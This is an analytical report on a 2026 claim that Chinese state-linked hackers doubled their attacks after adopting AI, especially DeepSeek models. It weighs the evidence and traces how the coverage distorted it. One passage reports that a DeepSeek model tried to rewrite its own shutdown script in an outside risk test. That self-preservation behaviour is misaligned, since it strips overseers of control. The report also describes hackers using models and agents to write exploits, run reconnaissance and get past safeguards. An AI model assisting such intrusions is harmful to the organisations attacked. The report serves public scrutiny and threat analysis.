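# The August 2026 Study of Chinese State-Linked Hackers Using DeepSeek

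## What does a reader need to know about DeepSeek, open models and state-linked hacking?

In August 2026 TeamT5, a security company in Taipei, reported that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, and that they preferred the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bloomberg published the findings, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's text under the title *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Whether the claim holds up depends a good deal on how people access DeepSeek's models and how a firm such as TeamT5 detects attacks.

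### DeepSeek and its models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou in eastern China, makes large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. It became widely known abroad in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Its later releases include V3.2 in December 2025, a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro on August 13, according to its release list for software developers (DeepSeek, 2026).

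*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's technical report on the V4 preview, describes two sizes of the model. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) and Flash has 284 billion. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small share of the parameters is active at a time. Pro uses 49 billion, about 3%, which keeps it cheap to run for its size. Both models can take in a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. DeepSeek itself estimated that Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests.

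DeepSeek released a newer line, V4.1, in September. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), and DeepSeek reported that it beat Chinese rivals on several tests, including CyberGym, which measures how well a model can work with real software flaws. DeepSeek said an October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, scored better and worked faster, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). V4.1 came out after TeamT5 had gone public, so the hackers used earlier models for anything they had achieved by August. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

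### Two ways to use a DeepSeek model

The simpler way to use DeepSeek is the hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers. People reach it through a website or app, and programs reach it through an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. DeepSeek can see these requests and refuse them.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights (their trained parameters), so anyone can download, run and change the models. This makes them open-weight models, though the press often calls them "open-source". Most of the releases carry the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That licence lets people use, alter and resell the material with hardly any conditions.

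The August version of Pro is too large for an ordinary laptop, at 893 gigabytes according to Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks new releases (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). It needs a server with several specialised chips, which a group can buy or rent. The April preview of Flash was much easier to run, at 160 gigabytes by Willison's count (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*). A group can also pay for access through another company that has downloaded the weights, in which case that company sees the traffic instead of DeepSeek.

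In each case, the model by itself only produces text. To scan a network or run a command, it needs an agent framework, which the user chooses. This software passes the model's output to other tools, feeds the results back to the model and repeats this over many steps.

Different forms of access allow different safeguards against misuse. The table shows where each safeguard can operate, but not how well it works.

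| Safeguard | DeepSeek's hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals (the model declines harmful requests) | Present | Present at download, but whoever runs the model can retrain it |
| Filters on requests and answers | DeepSeek can apply them; it requires them in public-facing apps built on its API | None, unless whoever runs the model adds some |
| Monitoring of use | Possible, since requests pass through DeepSeek's computers | DeepSeek cannot see the use |
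| Closing of accounts | Possible | There is no account to close |

DeepSeek offers "safety checks" that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Developers must switch them on in apps for the public, but that requirement doesn't cover a hacking group's private script.

People who download DeepSeek's weights do not get the filters that run on its servers, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and according to ChinaTechNews a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. That test did not involve hacking, but it suggests that a fair part of a model's good behaviour can depend on the provider's filters.

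DeepSeek has begun to treat its hosted service and its downloadable models differently. Under a policy of December 3, 2026, approval of a model for the hosted service no longer covers its release for download. The company must test candidates for open release without service-level safeguards, because others could run them that way (TechNode (2026), in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*). Cyberattacks are one of the four risk areas it must assess. The policy also includes licence and acceptable-use terms among the measures for open weights, and DeepSeek promises to follow public reports about released models (程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). Terms of use are unlikely to deter state-linked hackers. The policy also applies only to future releases, and nobody can recall the copies of V4 that people have already downloaded.

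### The stages of an intrusion

Take an invented company, Lantern Pumps, which makes industrial pumps in Taiwan, and a group of hackers who want its designs.

They start with reconnaissance, which means gathering information on a target before breaking in. They list Lantern's internet addresses, look up who works there, and notice that the company runs its email on an old server. Next they need an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The flaw in Lantern's mail software is already public, so they adapt someone else's code.

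When the exploit works, the hackers enter the mail server and take control of it. They leave a small hidden program on it so that they can return. The pump designs aren't on the mail server, so the hackers have to move from one breached computer to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. They find a password on the server and use it to reach the machine where the engineers keep their drawings. They then steal the drawings by copying them to a computer they rent abroad.

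Some intrusions begin by deceiving a person rather than exploiting a software flaw. The *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes a China-aligned group that wrote to its targets for weeks under false business identities before sending anything harmful. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long period.

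The stages also differ in who can notice them. Security software on Lantern's machines may catch the hidden program or a strange login. Reconnaissance happens largely outside the company, so Lantern may never learn of it.

Attack volume, the number of attacks a firm counts in a period, depends on what the firm can see and what it counts as an attack. Suppose the hackers tried their exploit on 300 companies, including Lantern, and got into four. Analysts could correctly record this as one campaign, four intrusions or 300 attempts.

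### Agencies, contractors and tool sellers

A state-linked group is a hacking group that researchers or governments tie to a state, whether as staff, contractor or beneficiary. All three kinds of tie occur in China's case. Some hackers serve in the military. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with stealing secrets from American companies. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, works through regional bureaus, which often use private firms. In 2018 American prosecutors charged two men over a long espionage campaign. The men worked for a company in Tianjin and, according to the indictment, acted in association with the ministry's bureau there. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also buys hacking services from private firms. Beijing denies that it sponsors hacking.

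The best-documented contractor is i-Soon, a Shanghai company whose internal files appeared online in February 2024. A year later, the Justice Department charged eight of its employees and two police officers. Prosecutors said i-Soon sometimes broke into computers at an agency's request, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. A Chinese agency can therefore end up with data from an attack that the state did not order. The company's price was roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it opened.

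Some firms only make the tools that the contractors use. Researchers found one through a shared drive it had left open to the public, which held thousands of screenshots of its daily work. NDTV describes it as a start-up of about ten people that sold its hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). At least four groups, each with its own campaigns, bought the software. One group's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

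This trade makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack. If four groups use the same program, finding it in a victim's network no longer identifies the group. The trade also means that a single supplier who uses a language model to write code faster can speed up several groups at once, even if none of them has ever used DeepSeek.

### Why one group has several names

Attribution is the judgment of who carried out an attack, and it usually takes two steps. Analysts first group intrusions that share features such as malware, rented servers or similar targets, and give the group a name. They then try to identify the people behind it, and the clues can be slight. TrendAI inferred where one hacker came from partly because comments in some AI-written code were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China.

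Threat-intelligence firms, which track hacking groups and sell their findings to governments and businesses, each use their own data and choose their own names for the groups. Microsoft names groups after weather and uses "Typhoon" for those linked to China. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, uses animals, as in Mustang Panda. Others use numbers, as in APT24. TeamT5's names include Huapi, Teleboyi, Grimfengxi and Slime22. Most other firms call Huapi "BlackTech", a group that American and Japanese agencies publicly linked to China in 2023.

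The names that different security firms give to well-known hacking groups can almost be matched one to one. But two firms seldom see the same set of intrusions, so the clusters of activity they name may overlap without matching. TrendAI writes that its Earth Naga is "associated with" Microsoft's Flax Typhoon, which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same group. TrendAI also reports that hackers who were "possibly" a group it calls Earth Lamia used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American developer Anthropic, inside an organisation in Thailand. TeamT5 reports that Slime22 used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. Whether these are two groups or one can't be determined from the names. Anyone who adds up the cases in different firms' reports therefore risks counting some hackers twice.

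### TeamT5

TeamT5 was founded in 2014 and had about 90 employees in 2022, according to ITOCHU, a Japanese trading house that invested in it. The company database FINDIT lists 2017 as the founding year in its entry *TEAM T5 INC*. TeamT5's name refers to Taiwan and the firm's five founders.

Subscribers to TeamT5's ThreatVision service get reports on hacking groups and direct contact with the analysts. The analysts follow more than 260 adversaries, by the company's count on a trade-fair page at iThome. TeamT5's ThreatSonar products look for signs of intruders on customers' computers, and the company also helps clients clean up after a break-in. Its customers are government agencies, financial businesses and technology companies in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region, according to its entry at Taiwan Excellence, a Taiwanese export-promotion scheme. Most of them were outside Taiwan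 by 2023, according to a press release on PR Newswire.

TeamT5 is well placed to watch Chinese hackers. Attacks from China are the most common kind in Taiwan, and the firm's analysts are native Chinese speakers, as PR Newswire's *Team T5 Applauded by Frost & Sullivan* points out. The piece is advertising, but the advantage is real enough. An analyst who reads the hackers' notes and code comments without a translator will catch things that others miss, and a firm with software on the machines of frequent targets sees new malware early.

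TeamT5 knows most about the region and customers it serves, but Chinese groups also attack targets much further away. TrendAI, for example, lists organisations in Peru, Czechia and Germany among the targets of one campaign. TeamT5 also makes money from concern about the hackers it describes, and some of its clients are governments with a stake in the subject. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to want the underlying data or confirmation from a second firm.

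TeamT5 has less direct evidence of how hackers use AI than the AI companies have. OpenAI and Anthropic can look at what people ask their hosted models. Only DeepSeek can do that for its own hosted service, and when a group runs downloaded weights on its own server, no outsider has a record. TeamT5 has to work from what the hackers leave behind, in this case scripts and logs that it said it had obtained over the preceding months.

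## What did TeamT5 report, and how did the news reach the public?

Nearly everything the public knows about TeamT5's findings comes from one Bloomberg article, published on August 24 or 25, 2026, depending on the time zone. Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, had its own version online by 8:58 a.m. on the 25th, when it was still the evening of the 24th in New York.

### What TeamT5 told Bloomberg

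State-linked groups "more than doubled the amount of attacks they carried out" after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malicious software, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV ran. That claim covers AI in general, not DeepSeek specifically. TeamT5's researchers could not always identify the model the hackers used, but they said Chinese hackers tend to like DeepSeek's models because they perform well and can be customised.

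Even if both claims are true, they don't show how much of the rise involved DeepSeek. Bloomberg linked them more closely in its opening sentence, which described hackers "ramping up attacks" after building "DeepSeek and other open-source" models into their operations. Most headlines then named only DeepSeek.

Bloomberg didn't give the number of attacks before or after the doubling, so the rise could have been from 20 to 45 or from 2,000 to 4,500. It also gave no starting date, and it isn't clear whether the figure covers every Chinese state-linked group that TeamT5 follows or only the ones it has caught using AI.

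TeamT5 said that scripts and logs it had obtained in recent months showed hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A script is a short program that carries out a series of steps, and a log is a record of what software has done. Both can reveal which model was used. A script that sends requests to a model normally contains the model's name and the address of the computer that runs it, and a log may preserve the requests and answers. Finished malware usually contains no such information, which may be why TeamT5 could not always name the model.

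The article doesn't explain how TeamT5 got these files. Security firms often find such files on a breached customer's computers, or on a server that the hackers accidentally left unsecured. If most of TeamT5's files came from unsecured servers, they would be evidence mainly about careless hackers.

CyCraft, another Taiwanese security company, had found the screenshots of the start-up that sells hacking software, and Bloomberg reviewed the ones that showed the start-up's hackers consulting ChatGPT. Bloomberg does not say that it reviewed TeamT5's scripts and logs, so it may have relied on TeamT5's description of them.

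### Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi

TeamT5 gave three examples of groups using DeepSeek, and it was less sure of the model in one of them.

TeamT5 said Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to create exploit code, and it named the model without a "likely" or "possibly". Bloomberg did not report which software flaws the code targeted, whether it worked, or whether Grimfengxi used it against anyone. Readers can't tell from the article whether the code was a lightly edited copy of something already public or a working attack on a flaw nobody else had found, which would be far more serious.

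Huapi used a Chinese AI model to attack the email system of a Taiwanese company, and the researchers said the model was "likely" DeepSeek. Several other Chinese companies publish capable open-weight models, so it could have been one of theirs. Two governments have publicly linked Huapi to China, so its tie to the state is better documented than its use of DeepSeek. Bloomberg did not report whether the hackers got into the email system or how much of the work the model did.

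Teleboyi used "the platform", which in context means DeepSeek, to collect 1,000 IP addresses from the internet and map a company's domains. An IP address is the number that identifies a computer on a network, and domains are the names that people type to reach a website or mail server. Together they show an attacker which machines a company has exposed to the internet. This is reconnaissance, and fairly modest reconnaissance: ordinary scanning tools have produced much longer lists for years. The model may have saved Teleboyi some time, but it probably did not give the group an ability it lacked. (The word "platform" might suggest DeepSeek's hosted service rather than a downloaded copy. It is more likely a journalist's synonym.)

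None of these examples involves the "advanced malicious software" in TeamT5's main claim, although Grimfengxi's exploit code comes close. TeamT5 may well have other cases that it shares only with its customers. The three cases also aren't enough to establish that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek, which would take a count of how many groups used each model. Bloomberg didn't publish one.

### Charles Li's explanation

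Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers". Li said they prefer it because it is relatively powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails", meaning weak safeguards against use in hacking. Hackers also want Western models, he said, but getting past those models' safeguards takes "a lot more effort". Researchers whom Bloomberg did not name added that DeepSeek is cheap to run, whereas they believe Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 costs too much for hackers.

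Li tracks these groups professionally, so this opinion deserves some weight. But it is an analyst's impression, and Bloomberg reported no test or measurement to support "very low". The remark is also hard to interpret without knowing how the hackers accessed the model. If they used DeepSeek's hosted service, its filters and monitoring failed to stop them. If they downloaded the weights, those filters did not apply, and Li can only have meant the refusals trained into the model.

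DeepSeek could help settle this by searching its records for requests from the groups. The company did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, nor did China's foreign ministry or its embassy in Washington. Anthropic, whose Claude Code also came up in the article, did not answer questions. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company is committed to identifying and disrupting attempts to abuse its models. Nobody Bloomberg approached confirmed or disputed TeamT5's account.

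### Is there a TeamT5 study?

Bloomberg cites only statements by TeamT5 and its researchers. It mentions no study or report, although many people have called the findings a study. TeamT5 does not appear to have published a report or blog post on the subject, or given a public talk about it.

A fuller account may exist. TeamT5 says it regularly presents at international security forums, and iThome lists one of its researchers, Tay Cheng, as a speaker at CYBERSEC 2026, a Taiwanese security conference. Cheng works on Chinese espionage and cybercrime groups, but the listing has only a biography and no talk title. Subscribers to TeamT5's ThreatVision service may also have received the details privately.

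A threat-intelligence firm's technical report usually lists the hackers' servers and digital fingerprints of their files, so other firms can search their own records for the same traces and see whether they already know the group under another name. Bloomberg's article includes no such details, so another firm can't easily look for the scripts that TeamT5 found. Outsiders also can't check why TeamT5 tied a given script to Grimfengxi or Teleboyi, or why it thought Huapi's model was DeepSeek. They can't redo the count behind "more than doubled" either, because they don't know what TeamT5 counted as an attack.

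For now, the public has to take TeamT5's word for most of its findings. That doesn't make them improbable, because firms often hold back details to protect customers or to avoid warning the hackers.

### How the story changed as it spread

The number of outlets that carried the story makes it look better supported than it is, because the reports in NDTV, Deccan Chronicle and CybersecAsia all go back to the same Bloomberg article. NDTV ran Bloomberg's text under a new headline. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) carries Bloomberg's byline. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, presented the findings as new research from TeamT5 a day later, but it cited Yahoo and other news outlets rather than anything by TeamT5.

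Lianhe Zaobao credited Bloomberg and followed its report closely. It kept the statement that researchers could not always identify the model, and was slightly more cautious about Huapi, saying that the group "may" have used DeepSeek. It left out Li's name and the line about very low guardrails, but reported that DeepSeek's protections are relatively lax. Its headline begins with 研究 ("research" or "study"), which makes the findings sound more formal than they did in Bloomberg's report.

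The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* says that "state-affiliated and independent hackers" more than doubled their attacks "by integrating the AI model DeepSeek". TeamT5's figure covered only state-linked groups. The independent hackers may be a garbled reference to the start-up that sells hacking software. The word "by" is a bigger change, because it presents a rise that followed the adoption of AI as one that DeepSeek caused.

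Infobae, a Spanish-language news site based in Argentina, changed the most. In *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping*, Pérez Izquierdo (2026) wrote that DeepSeek's security controls were "practically nonexistent". That wording is Pérez Izquierdo's own and is stronger than Li's "very low". The article quotes Li accurately in the next paragraph, so a reader could easily mistake the stronger phrase for TeamT5's finding too.

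Pérez Izquierdo also mentioned a July report by the American security company Palo Alto Networks on a hacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan and ran attacks through DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) covered the case on July 31, several weeks before Bloomberg's article. According to Pérez Izquierdo, Palo Alto Networks backed TeamT5's "original report". The July case supports the general point that Chinese hackers use DeepSeek, but a report on one hacker can't confirm that attacks by many groups doubled.

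The table traces the main claims in the coverage to their origins.

| Claim in the coverage | Where it comes from | How it compares with what TeamT5 told Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks more than doubled after state-linked groups took up AI | TeamT5, through Bloomberg | This is TeamT5's claim |
| Attacks doubled after the groups adopted DeepSeek | Pérez Izquierdo; the OECD summary makes DeepSeek the cause | TeamT5 tied the rise to AI in general |
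| DeepSeek's controls are practically nonexistent | Pérez Izquierdo | Li called them "very low" |
| DeepSeek is the Chinese government's preferred tool | Pérez Izquierdo | Li called it the hackers' choice |
| AI does months of manual work in minutes | Pérez Izquierdo, who also quotes Palo Alto Networks on "hundreds of hours" | TeamT5 gave no figure for time saved |
| Claude and OpenAI's Codex refused tasks that DeepSeek carried out | The July case | TeamT5 said Western safeguards take more effort to bypass |

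The claim that Western AI models refused offensive tasks is the easiest to misread, because Pérez Izquierdo placed it directly after Li's quotation although it did not come from TeamT5. Pérez Izquierdo described it as the result of testing the models under the same conditions. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a separate entry on the knaithe case, also says that Western AI platforms refused such tasks because of their safety controls. TeamT5's own evidence was more mixed, since it had found Slime22 using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company.

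Combining the two investigations also makes it unclear who the attackers were. TeamT5 described groups that it ties to the Chinese state. Poireault and the OECD entry describe the July hacker as "Chinese-speaking", which doesn't by itself indicate a link to the government. Infobae described the same hacker under a headline about "Xi Jinping's hackers".

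## Does the doubling show that AI caused more attacks?

TeamT5's figure compares attacks before and after state-linked groups adopted AI, so it could be correct even if AI had little to do with the rise. The hackers' activity may have changed for other reasons in the same months, or TeamT5 may have become able to see more of it. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, attributes the rise to AI, much as the OECD summary does. It states that hackers using AI "are now able to launch" more than twice as many attacks.

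### What the figure leaves out

No published account explains what TeamT5 counted as one attack, and organisations count attacks very differently. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million Chinese attacks a day in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Taiwanese infrastructure suffered over 2.5 million Chinese cyberattacks per day in 2025*. The security company NSFOCUS counted 308 incidents worldwide for the entire year in its *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026). Most of the bureau's attacks must be automated probes, whereas NSFOCUS seems to count something closer to a campaign.

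AI could increase the number of attempted attacks without increasing the number of successful break-ins or campaigns. Suppose the hackers who went after Lantern Pumps had used a model to write a script that tried their exploit on 700 companies instead of 300. Their attempts would more than double, but they might still get into only four companies, and it would still be one campaign.

The starting date matters just as much. TechRadar reports that the Taiwanese bureau's count for 2025 was up 6% on the year before, while *China's AI-Powered Cyber Barrage Targets Taiwan's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the same count, 2.63 million attacks a day, as a rise of 113% since 2023. Both are correct, and together they imply about 1.2 million attacks a day in 2023 and 2.5 million in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came in 2024. Taiwan reported that doubling in January 2025, according to *Cyber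 menu 2025*, a review by Estonia's state cyber agency, RIA. DeepSeek released its R1 model that month, so the doubling happened before R1's release, though the hackers may already have been using other AI. If TeamT5's "before" period reaches back to 2023, its figure may include some of that earlier rise.

Without the absolute numbers, it is also hard to rule out chance, which could easily explain a rise from 4 attacks to 9 but not one from 400 to 900. It is unclear whether TeamT5 compared periods of equal length.

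If TeamT5 counted only the groups it had caught using AI, it may have picked out ones that were growing anyway, because busier groups leave more evidence and are easier to catch. A comparison with Chinese groups that did not use AI over the same period would help test this, but nobody has published one. If those groups' attacks also doubled, AI probably wasn't the main cause.

### How a count can double when attacks rise by a fifth

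In a hypothetical example, Chinese groups carry out 100 attacks in one year, and a security firm sees 20% of them, so it counts 20. The next year the groups carry out 120 attacks. The firm now has more customers and better software, so it sees 35% of them and counts 42. Its count has more than doubled, while the real number of attacks has risen by a fifth.

The firm could see only a small part of the attacks and still measure the rise correctly, as long as it saw the same share each year. If it had seen 20% in both years, it would have counted 20 and then 24, and got the rise right. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI incidents in general, that trends are more reliable than totals provided the biases stay the same. It warns that a raw count mixes how often harm occurs with how widely people use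 a technology and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm.

The firm's count can also understate an increase. If the groups carried out 350 attacks in the second year and the firm saw only 12% of them, it would again count 42 and miss most of the increase. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect, so TeamT5 may have understated the rise.

The share of attacks that TeamT5 sees could have changed for several reasons. Security software reports only on the machines where customers have installed it. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on small businesses in Australia, criticizes data from the security company Symantec for covering only those willing and able to pay. When a security firm gains customers, its count of attacks can rise even if hackers' behavior hasn't changed. Better detection tools can also raise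 the count, and AI may be improving those tools. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI is better at detection than at deception and will probably help defenders more than attackers.

Hackers' use of AI can make their attacks easier to find. An agent framework may record each target and command, so investigators who find one forgotten server can discover dozens of attacks that no victim had noticed. If TeamT5 added the attacks in its newly obtained scripts and logs to its count, it had a source of evidence for the "after" period that it lacked for the "before" period. Such finds may be uncommon, though. The British security company Sophos (2026) reported that AI use is often invisible in the data its products collect. It could prove AI use in one case because the attackers had left their development framework on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos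 concluded that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly show.

Other changes would lower the count. 葉 (2026) reported in *AI 助長駭客攻擊暴增 美資安巨頭防線告急拒接新客戶* that in November 2026 several large American security companies were so busy that they were turning away organisations without an existing contract. A firm that does this never sees some of the attacks it would once have investigated. AI-written malware can also hide who is responsible for an attack. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware, and expects analysts to find it much harder to tell which attacks come from the same group. If TeamT5 fails to recognise a group behind new tools, it may leave that group's attacks out of its count or attribute them to a group that doesn't exist.

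Researchers have long known about these problems. *Command & Control*, a 2014 review of how hackers control malware remotely, says that targeted attacks are spread so widely that no single company or agency may see enough of them, and that organisations define such attacks differently. It adds that critics have often accused security companies of over-reporting, which can help sales. The same difficulties now affect AI. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, a 2026 paper on AI and software flaws, notes that even Verizon and Mandiant, whose annual figures the industry relies on, sample different kinds of events.

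*You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) summarises a study in which Bouwman and colleagues compared the technical traces that two leading threat-intelligence firms had listed for each of 22 hacking groups. The lists barely overlapped, so a doubling in one firm's records may not appear in another's.

### Other reasons the hackers may have been busier

Even if the rise is real, AI is not the only possible cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as the number of attempts per attacker multiplied by the number of attackers, with AI, divided by the same product without it. If 40% more hackers each made 45% more attempts, attacks would roughly double (1.4 × 1.45 = 2.03). The extra attempts per hacker might be due to AI and the extra hackers to ordinary hiring.

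Hiring is a plausible explanation for the doubling, since Chinese agencies can buy from many contractors and the contractors can share tools. But nobody outside China has a good count of the people involved. China's defence budget, which rose by 7.2% in 2025 according to CIONET's *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* (a reprint of a Trend Micro report), is poor evidence about the hiring of hackers because it also pays for ships and missiles.

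Political tension has a clearer link to attacks. TechRadar reports, citing the security bureau's data, that Chinese attacks on Taiwan in 2025 often coincided with military patrols or political events. China also held frequent exercises around the island that year. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), which draws on more than 1,500 technical reports from 2014 to 2023, also found that geopolitical events influenced such groups' campaigns. TeamT5 would notice a surge against Taiwan more than most firms would, because it is based in Taipei. But tension could explain the doubling only if it was higher after the groups adopted AI than before, and it was already high in 2023 and 2024.

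New software flaws can cause sudden bursts of attacks. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used email server or network device, every organisation that hasn't installed the fix becomes a possible target. Lithuania's national cyber security centre (NKSC) reported in its *CTAC 2025 Yearly Report* that attacks in 2025 centred on flaws of this kind, and it saw less AI-driven crime than people had predicted. Chinese hackers are quick to use new flaws, according to TechNadu's summary of research by the security group Cisco Talos. But AI could also contribute to such a burst, because a model that helps hackers adapt published exploit code lets them attack more organisations before those organisations install the fix. The flaw and the model would then both be causes, and dividing the increase between them would be partly arbitrary.

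### The case that AI caused the rise

AI may have led to more attacks by saving hackers time. Skilled people are scarce, and a group that spends fewer hours on each target can attack more targets. TeamT5 described groups using AI for routine work such as collecting addresses and mapping a company's domains, which a model can do for many companies at once. Suppliers can save time too. The start-up that sells hacking software used ChatGPT to help build a module.

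TeamT5's scripts and logs also come from real operations, so they are better evidence than hackers' online boasts about AI tools they may hardly use. TeamT5's analysts presumably know whether their company gained many customers during the period and could have allowed for it.

The timing also fits. Models became much better at long technical tasks in 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2026, TrendAI observed AI in more stages of intrusions, including China-aligned groups' work on exploits and malware. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said in November that teams of a few people could now reach hundreds of organisations, according to 葉. The same article describes a group with suspected links to Chinese intelligence that had used AI tools made for developers since mid-October. It targeted hundreds of organisations and broke into several. These attacks came after TeamT5's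 claim, so they can't explain the doubling, but they make a large effect from AI easier to believe.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI's most urgent effect is to make existing methods faster. If so, hackers would probably carry out more attacks of familiar kinds, which is roughly what TeamT5 described. If the groups also adopted AI at different times and each became busier soon afterwards, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to a single political crisis or software flaw. TeamT5's wording is compatible with this timing, but nobody has published the dates.

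All this makes it likely that AI increased the number of attacks, but it doesn't show that AI doubled them. Logs can prove that hackers used AI in an attack, but not that they would have skipped the attack without it. To double its attacks with the same staff, a group must also halve the human hours that each one takes. If scanning and coding took up 30% of those hours and AI did all of that work without taking any staff time, the group could carry out only about 43% more attacks. AI could easily save more than half the hours in routine attempts on many companies. It might not in a long espionage operation, because people still have to choose targets, stay hidden and read what they steal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* even projected fewer attacks from the most capable espionage groups when they used the AI of 2025, though that result comes from a model rather than from observed attacks.

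The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sensibly lists the trend in each kind of cyberattack and AI's possible involvement in separate columns of its table of cyber threats. For example, it lists an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a year, but does not present that rise as evidence of AI use.

### Data that would separate the explanations

TeamT5 could test much of this with its own records. The table lists what it should find if a given explanation accounted for most of the rise.

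| Main cause | What TeamT5's records should contain |
|---|---|
| AI saved the hackers time | Each group's attacks rise soon after it adopts AI, and by more than those of groups without AI |
| More staff or contractors | More people at work, with about as many attacks per person as before |
| Tension over Taiwan | A rise mainly against Taiwanese targets, around drills and political events, with or without AI |
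| New software flaws | Bursts of attacks through the same few flaws |
| More customers or better detection | Little rise among long-standing customers, once analysts apply the same detection rules to both periods |
| AI use that leaves logs | A much smaller rise once analysts exclude attacks they know about only from logs |

The most useful comparison would be with similar groups that don't use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that attacks by groups using AI rose from 50 to 110, while attacks by the other groups rose from 50 to 90. AI would then account for about 20 of the 60 extra attacks. But some of the groups counted as not using AI would be using it without being detected, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it was.

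Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining, before counting anything, who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. TeamT5 might ask, "Among organisations that ran our software throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026, how many did Chinese state-linked groups break into each quarter?" An answer would be much more informative than "more than doubled", even if the number were small.

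The other evidence would come from AI companies' own records. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Records like these could show when a group first used a model, and investigators could compare that date with the dates of its attacks. DeepSeek could date first use in the same way, but only for groups that used its hosted service. The number of bans would be a poor measure of attacks because companies that invest more in detection find more violations, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out in a discussion of AI insurance.

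## Do other investigators see the same rise?

Governments and other security companies also reported more AI-assisted attacks in 2026. None has published a comparison like TeamT5's of attacks by Chinese state-linked groups before and after they started using AI. Most of the increase they describe came in September and October, after Bloomberg's article.

### Taiwan's attack in July

Taiwan's government had reported an AI-assisted attack shortly before TeamT5 went public. On August 13 its digital ministry said security monitors had noticed unusual attacks on government bodies in July, according to Lianhe Zaobao, which cited Reuters. Taiwan's cyber security institute investigated and began issuing warnings on July 20. The ministry said the attackers were based abroad and combined manual hacking with AI agents such as Open Claw. It did not mention China. Open Claw is an agent framework that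 can run on many companies' models, so we can't tell from its use whether DeepSeek was involved.

A day before the ministry's statement, the Israeli security company Dream described what may be the same attack. Dream said several AI agents had worked together for four days. The agents stole personnel records from Taiwan's justice ministry and dozens of passwords from officials, and scanned the systems of Taiwan's nuclear safety regulator for flaws. Dream refused to share its data with Reuters or to say which government the hackers had attacked. The Financial Times, which Dream had briefed first, reported that the victims were Taiwanese government bodies.

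One attack can't show a trend, but Taiwan also publishes statistics. Its National Security Bureau counted only 6% more attacks per day on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, in 2025 than in 2024. Even if the doubling TeamT5 reported took place during 2025, the two findings are compatible. The bureau counted about 960 million attacks that year, and a few hacking groups could double their break-ins without visibly changing that total.

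If the doubling took place in 2026, the bureau will probably not release an annual count to compare with it before January 2027, since it released the 2025 count in January 2026.

### A sharp rise from September

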